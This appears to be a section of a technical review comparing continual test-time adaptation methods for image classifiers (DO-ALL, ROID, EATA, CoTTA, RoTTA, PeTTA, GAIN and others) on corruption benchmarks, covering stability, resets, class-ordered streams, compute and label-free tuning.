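A source model that fails on the current images may still be reliable on images like those it trained on. *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in an add-on called DO-ALL. Before deployment, DO-ALL condenses the source dataset into a small set of synthetic images (dataset distillation) and records the source model's predictions and features for each. During the stream, it matches every test image to the synthetic image with the most similar features. It then trains the adapted model to keep the source model's predictions on the matched synthetic images, to change its predictions smoothly between each test image and its match, and to keep the features of the test and synthetic images similar.

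DO-ALL also anchors the weights selectively. After an update, it estimates how much the change to each group of weights increased the loss on the synthetic images. It moves the most harmful groups up to 5% of the way back to θ₀ and leaves the others alone. Unlike RMemSafe's gate, this test doesn't depend on the source model's predictions for the current shift.

Adding DO-ALL to ROID raised accuracy on CCC from 48.5% to 48.9% on Easy, 39.2% to 39.6% on Medium and 13.2% to 15.5% on Hard. The gain was largest on Hard, where the source model is weakest, though ROID's results there also varied by about 2.5 points between runs. On the short ImageNet-C stream, DO-ALL lowered ROID's error from 54.5% to 53.6%, and the selective return to θ₀ accounted for 0.4 points of that reduction.

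Matching also matters, as choosing synthetic images at random gave an ImageNet-C error of 54.0%. For ROID, one image per class worked almost as well as ten, with errors of 53.7% and 53.6%. Someone with access to the source data still has to create the images before deployment, but Jang and colleagues found that images distilled with one network also worked for another, so a single set could serve several models.

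## How much adaptation does each remedy give up for stability?

Pulling a model toward its source weights hurts accuracy early in a stream, before an unanchored model has had time to degrade, and helps later. The table therefore compares short and long streams, giving ResNet-50 accuracy in percent. The first two columns come from Marsden and colleagues, who used 5,000 images per ImageNet-C corruption. The rest come from Lim and colleagues, whose long ImageNet-C stream has 50,000 images per corruption.

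| | First corruption (Gaussian noise) | Short ImageNet-C stream | Long ImageNet-C stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 2.2 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| Batch statistics only | 15.1 | 31.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Tent | 18.3 | 37.4 | – | – | – | – |
| CoTTA | 15.5 | 36.9 | 35.5 | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| RoTTA | 11.7 | 32.7 | 29.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
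| EATA | 23.7 | 42.0 | 47.8 | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| PeTTA | – | – | 31.6 | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 |
| ROID | 28.3 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with periodic full resets | – | – | 48.0 | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |

On the first corruption, CoTTA is only 0.4 points better than plain renormalization, because its predictions come from a teacher that still consists mostly of source weights. EATA is 8.6 points better and ROID is 13.2 points better. Their pulls barely interfere with early learning because they are close to zero while the weights are near θ₀. Both methods also choose or weight their training images more carefully than Tent does, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the pull. Comparisons within each method suggest a small loss, at most 0.3 points on average from EATA's penalty on short streams and 1.2 to 1.4 points from ROID's averaging on datasets with a single shift.

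CoTTA adapts slowly at first but still isn't stable on CCC, where it does much worse than the source model on Easy and Medium. EATA and ROID perform nearly the same on those two streams, but only ROID also does much better than the source model on Hard.

PeTTA beats the source model on every stream in the table but trails ROID by 13 points on CCC-Easy. Its accuracy on the long ImageNet-C stream (31.6%) is almost the same as plain renormalization's on the short one (31.4%). A longer stream shouldn't help renormalization, which never changes the weights, so in these tests PeTTA seems to have given up nearly all the benefit of changing its weights.

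Periodic full resets are a useful baseline because they need no measure of drift or importance. With a reset every 1,000 batches, even ETA beats CoTTA, RoTTA and PeTTA on all three CCC levels. Adding the same resets to ROID lowers its accuracy by 0.2 points on Easy and 0.4 on Medium, but raises it by 2.9 on Hard. The losses occur right after a reset. Lim and colleagues compared the ten batches before and after each of ETA's resets. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the model took an average of 214 batches to recover. The other resets raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The effect of resets also depends on timing. When they randomly varied the length of each corruption on CCC-Hard, full resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%.

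### When images of one class arrive together

Hoang and colleagues repeated their streams 20 times with images of the same class bunched together. The table gives error rates in percent.

| | ImageNet-C, 1st visit | ImageNet-C, 20th visit | CIFAR-10-C, 1st visit | CIFAR-10-C, 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0 | 82.0 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| CoTTA | 98.6 | 99.7 | 82.2 | 89.3 |
| EATA | 60.4 | 99.0 | 81.6 | 89.4 |
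| RoTTA | 68.3 | 99.6 | 24.6 | 70.3 |
| ROID | 62.7 | 62.5 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| PeTTA | 65.3 | 60.2 | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| Periodic full resets | 72.2 | 73.1 | 31.1 | 32.4 |

To handle bunched classes, RoTTA trains on a small memory of recent images, balanced across the predicted classes, and normalizes with running averages of μ and σ instead of the current batch's values. This works well at first, but RoTTA has nothing to pull its weights back toward θ₀. On ImageNet-C, its error fell to 61.8% by the third visit but climbed to 95.1% by the eighth. On CIFAR-10-C, its error exceeded the source model's on the seventh visit. Hoang and colleagues also ran RoTTA on CCC, where its error reached 100% after about 40,000 steps. Lim and colleagues' CCC results agree, so the decline isn't limited to one study or to repeated streams.

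ROID is stable, but on CIFAR-10-C its error rate is far above the source model's. The likely cause is normalization. ROID anchors γ and β but recomputes μ and σ from every batch, and images of the same class arriving together distort these statistics. Renormalization alone had a similar error (73.4%) in *NOTE*'s test. ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes, so even a batch of grouped images usually contains many of them, which may be why ROID works there. Sorting the images completely by class removes this mix, and in Marsden and colleagues' tests, renormalization then raised a ResNet-50's error from 82.0% to 95.8%.

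Using a different network can solve this problem without changing the anchor. Vision transformers normalize each image separately, so the other images in the batch don't affect the normalization. With ViT-B/16 on class-sorted images from ImageNet-D109, ROID's error was 31.7%, versus the source model's 53.6%. ROID even benefits from the sorting, because it multiplies its predictions by an estimate of how common each class is in the current batch. Across Marsden and colleagues' class-sorted tests, this correction lowered the mean error from 45.7% to 26.8%.

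CoTTA's results depend just as much on the order of the images. In Lim and colleagues' test with four severe corruptions and images not bunched by class, its accuracy rose from 18.8% on the first visit to 37.2% on the twentieth, almost level with ROID's 38.0%. A method that adapts slowly can therefore catch up if the same shifts keep returning. When images were bunched by class, CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C was close to chance from the first visit.

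Rankings can also reverse between datasets. TRIBE, which trains with three networks, had the lowest average error (17.5%) on Hoang and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C stream, but its error reached 99.9% on ImageNet-C.

### Why PeTTA does worse in another study

Hoang et al. and Lim et al. both tested PeTTA on CCC and got very different results. Hoang et al. don't say which difficulty level they used, but their source model's 83% error matches Medium.

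| Accuracy on CCC (%) | Hoang and colleagues | Lim and colleagues, Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 17 | 16.9 |
| Periodic full resets | 25 | 39.4 |
| PeTTA | 36 | 22.6 |

The difference for resets probably comes from their frequency. Hoang and colleagues describe a reset after every 1,000 images, or about 16 batches of 64, whereas Lim and colleagues reset after every 1,000 batches. The ImageNet-C results support this explanation. One visit has 75,000 images, so a model that resets every 1,000 batches would have run for most of the first visit before its first reset. Its error should then have been close to EATA's 60.4%, but it was 72.2%. A model that resets every 16 batches has little time to learn, so Hoang and colleagues' comparison understates what resets can do.

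PeTTA's drop is harder to explain. On Lim and colleagues' four severe corruptions, its accuracy was stable, at 11.9% on the first visit and 12.4% on the twentieth. But it apparently learned nothing useful, since Marsden and colleagues' figures for the same corruptions imply about 16% for plain renormalization. RoTTA started at a similar level (12.5%), which suggests that the cause is something the two methods share.

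One possible cause of PeTTA's weakness on Lim and colleagues' streams is its running average of μ and σ, which it takes from RoTTA and updates by 5% per step. If a corruption lasts 78 batches, about a quarter of the statistics in use, averaged over those batches, will come from earlier conditions. Marsden and colleagues also suspect that outdated statistics hurt RoTTA after abrupt changes. The same averaging protects both methods when classes are bunched, so it may also explain PeTTA's advantage on Hoang and colleagues' streams.

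Outdated statistics matter much less when a corruption lasts for hundreds of batches, so they can't explain PeTTA's result on the long ImageNet-C stream. PeTTA's pull toward the source weights may be too strong there, since severe corruption can raise its drift measure before the weights have moved. Lim and colleagues ran all methods from one shared code base, and differences in implementation or settings could also have contributed.

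### The same remedy on another network

CoTTA's results also vary by network. On the short ImageNet-C stream with ViT-B/16, Marsden and colleagues measured an error of 77.0% for CoTTA, compared with 60.2% for the unadapted source model and 45.0% for ROID. CoTTA's error had a standard deviation of 13.3 points over five runs. Robust Mean Teacher was nearly as bad, with an error of 72.9% and a standard deviation of 12.0 points. Both methods train every weight, while the methods that trained only normalization layers all improved on the source model.

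CoTTA lowered the error of Swin-B, another vision transformer, from 64.0% to 59.3%, so transformers in general aren't the problem. It can also help ViT-B/16. In *Not Every Correction Helps*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that CoTTA had 54.8% error on that network, against 55.8% for the source model. The different source errors suggest that the two studies started from different pretrained weights. The learning rate may have differed too, and Sójka and colleagues found that CoTTA is very sensitive to it. One study's CoTTA result on a new network is therefore weak evidence of what another study will find.

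### Returning to clean images

Marsden and colleagues compared how much methods forget by alternating each corruption with the clean ImageNet validation set, 50,000 images at a time. CoTTA's error on the clean set rose steadily with each return to it. EATA prevented most of the forgetting, and ROID prevented even more, nearly matching the source model's clean accuracy.

The test somewhat favors methods that recover quickly. A clean stretch lasts 782 steps with batches of 64 images. Under ROID's averaging, the effect of earlier updates halves every 69 steps, so the drift left from the last corruption averages about 13% of its initial size over the stretch. CoTTA's teacher recovers much more slowly, and would still have 46% of its earlier drift at the end even if the student returned to θ₀ at once. But this delay alone would make the clean error level off after a few corruptions, so a steady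 rise suggests that CoTTA's restoration wasn't removing the damage as fast as it built up.

### Computation, memory and source data

Marsden and colleagues counted passes through a ResNet-50 on the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R. The table gives their counts per image and adds what each method needs besides the source model.

| | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image | Share of weights trained | Extra data |
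|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.21% | none |
| EATA | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.21% | source-like images or stored importance values |
| ROID | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.21% | none |
| RoTTA | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.21% | memory of test images |
| CoTTA | 3.0 | 1.0 | 100% | none, apart from a confidence threshold |
| Robust Mean Teacher | 3.0 | 2.0 | 100% | class prototypes and source images |

EATA needs the least computation during adaptation because it skips the backward pass for most images, though this doesn't include the passes it needs beforehand to estimate the importance of each weight. PeTTA needs RoTTA's memory of test images, feature statistics from source-like data, and an extra pass through the source model.

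CoTTA made three forward passes per image on this dataset, so it did not use its 32 augmented copies. The number of passes depends on how often the source model's confidence falls below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues counted 5.1 passes per image on ImageNet-C, which would mean CoTTA made the copies for roughly one image in 15.

Lim and colleagues measured 0.083 seconds per batch of 64 images for ETA and 0.125 seconds for ROID. Adding full resets to ROID took no measurable extra time, while adding their own adaptive resets and the supporting parts raised the total to 0.200 seconds. Their ROID code stores a complete second copy of the network, although the method needs only the source values of the normalization layers.

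Memory use also depends on the implementation. A network without batch normalization can process images one at a time, add up their gradients and update after 64 images. With ViT-B/16, this cut ROID's peak GPU memory from 10.9 GB to 0.69 GB, and its error barely changed (44.2% and 44.1%). A ResNet-50 can't do the same without losing its batch statistics, and very small batches can sharply reduce its accuracy. On CCC-Easy, ROID's accuracy was 16.9% with four images per batch and 0.1% with two. Averaging with θ₀ can't compensate for μ and σ estimated from two images.

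### Choosing settings without labels

A deployed model has no labeled validation set, so most researchers tune on a labeled benchmark and reuse the settings. Lim and colleagues chose theirs on 5% of one CCC-Hard stream and kept them for every dataset. This tuning was modest, but the settings didn't carry over between networks. The factor that controls how many layers to reset is 20 for ResNet-50 and 0.1 for ViT-B/16.

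The choice of tuning stream can also decide whether a method works at all. Lim and colleagues compared formulas for the momentum of the running average that triggers their resets. Two of them gave these accuracies, in percent:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with the best result on Easy | 51.5 | 42.4 | 0.3 |
| Formula they chose | 51.2 | 42.4 | 21.4 |

Someone who tuned on Easy would have picked the formula that fails on Hard. Tuning on the hardest stream available is safer, especially if the formulas differ by only a few tenths of a point on easy streams.

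Settings don't carry over reliably between methods either. ROID with full resets every 1,000 steps had a mean accuracy of 34.5% over the three CCC levels. When Lim and colleagues reset their own method at the same interval, its mean accuracy was 7.7%, but it was 35.9% with resets every 20,000 steps.

Some warning signs don't require labels. One is the total variation distance between the true and predicted class frequencies,

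½ Σ |p(c) − p̂(c)|,

where p(c) is the true share of class c and p̂(c) is its share of the predictions. As Marsden and colleagues point out, the error rate can't be lower than this distance. Suppose ten classes are equally common but a model predicts "deer" for half the images and divides the rest evenly among the other classes. The distance is 0.4, so at least 40% of the predictions are wrong. An operator who knows the usual class frequencies could reject any setting that produces such a result. The check has to cover enough images for the frequencies to even out, particularly when classes arrive in bunches.

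Lim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the concentration of ETA's predictions on a few classes and its accuracy on CCC-Hard. Concentration is therefore a good warning sign of collapse, but because ETA collapses severely on that stream, the correlation is weaker evidence that concentration can help choose between two stable settings. Both signals can also miss a model that spreads its mistakes evenly. ROID's training favors varied predictions, so both might miss its 72.7% error on CIFAR-10-C. Hoang and colleagues cite AETTA (2024), a method that estimates an adapting model's accuracy without labels. Such estimates could rank candidate settings directly if they remain reliable when the model is confidently wrong.

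The alternative is a method that rarely needs retuning. Marsden and colleagues kept ROID's averaging at α = 0.99 across 31 networks and four ImageNet-based datasets. ROID beat plain renormalization in every comparison and did worse than the source model only with two small MobileNetV3 networks on ImageNet-Sketch. This is better evidence than a sweep on one network, though none of these streams was as long or as hard as CCC-Hard.

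### Freezing the weights and correcting the predictions

The strongest anchor keeps every weight at θ₀, so the weights can't drift, but the predictions can still be corrected. LAME, an earlier method of this kind, adjusts the predictions within each batch so that similar images tend to get the same label. This helps when images of the same class arrive together. In Hoang and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C test, LAME's error was 31.1%, compared with 43.5% for the source model, and it didn't rise over 20 visits. But with images in random order, LAME raised a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C from 82.0% to 93.5%, because it tends to predict too few classes.

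Zhang and colleagues' method, GAIN, tries to judge whether a correction is worth making. It keeps running statistics of the features that the frozen network produces, including a center for each class. For every image, GAIN goes through four steps:

1. The source model gives a prediction s and a set of features.
2. GAIN makes a second prediction, q, which favors classes whose centers are close to those features.
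3. It blends the two, so that the final probability of class c is proportional to s(c)^(1−λ) q(c)^λ.
4. It uses the image to update the class centers, giving it less weight if the source model doesn't support the final answer.

λ sets how far the second prediction replaces the source prediction, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1. Suppose the source model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the second prediction, based on the class centers, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. At λ = 0.5, the result is about 0.38 and 0.62, so the answer changes to "dog". GAIN chooses λ for each image by estimating how much the correction would improve the prediction. The estimate accounts for uncertainty in the class centers, which is greatest for classes with little evidence so far.

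On ImageNet-C with ViT-B/16, GAIN reached 61.9% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for the source model, 45.2% for CoTTA and 60.8% for ROID. Much of the improvement comes from the class centers, since a fixed λ of 0.5 already gave 59.7%. Replacing the source prediction completely gave 58.6%. GAIN needs one forward pass per image and no backward pass, and it ran 15.9 times as fast as CoTTA. With batches of 64, it used 0.81 GB of memory, far less than CoTTA's 23 GB but no less than ROID uses when it processes images one at a time.

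Zhang and colleagues also report that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.0 points for GAIN and 60.7 for ROID. ROID's gap almost equals its accuracy, which implies that its recorded confidences were close to zero. ROID's class-frequency correction may explain this. With 1,000 classes, the correction multiplies each probability by about 0.001, and the results aren't probabilities unless the code then rescales them to add up to 1. So the figure is poor evidence that ROID is badly calibrated.

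On low-contrast images, the source model's accuracy was only 8.6%, but GAIN reached 61.9% with the same frozen features, so those features still separated the classes well. On glass blur, GAIN raised accuracy from 21.2% to 44.1%, but ROID, which updates the weights, reached 50.6%. Updating the weights can sometimes recover detail that the frozen layers miss, which correcting the predictions can't do.

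GAIN avoids weight drift, but its statistics can still become inaccurate. Each class center starts from the source classifier's weights, which count as much as three images, so this anchor weakens quickly as evidence accumulates. The source prediction is a permanent anchor, both in the blend and in the weight given to new evidence. Over ten passes through the same corruptions, GAIN's accuracy rose from 61.9% to about 62.5%. But the evidence totals for each class never decay, so new images move the centers less and less, and GAIN could be slow to adapt to a new kind of shift late in a long stream.
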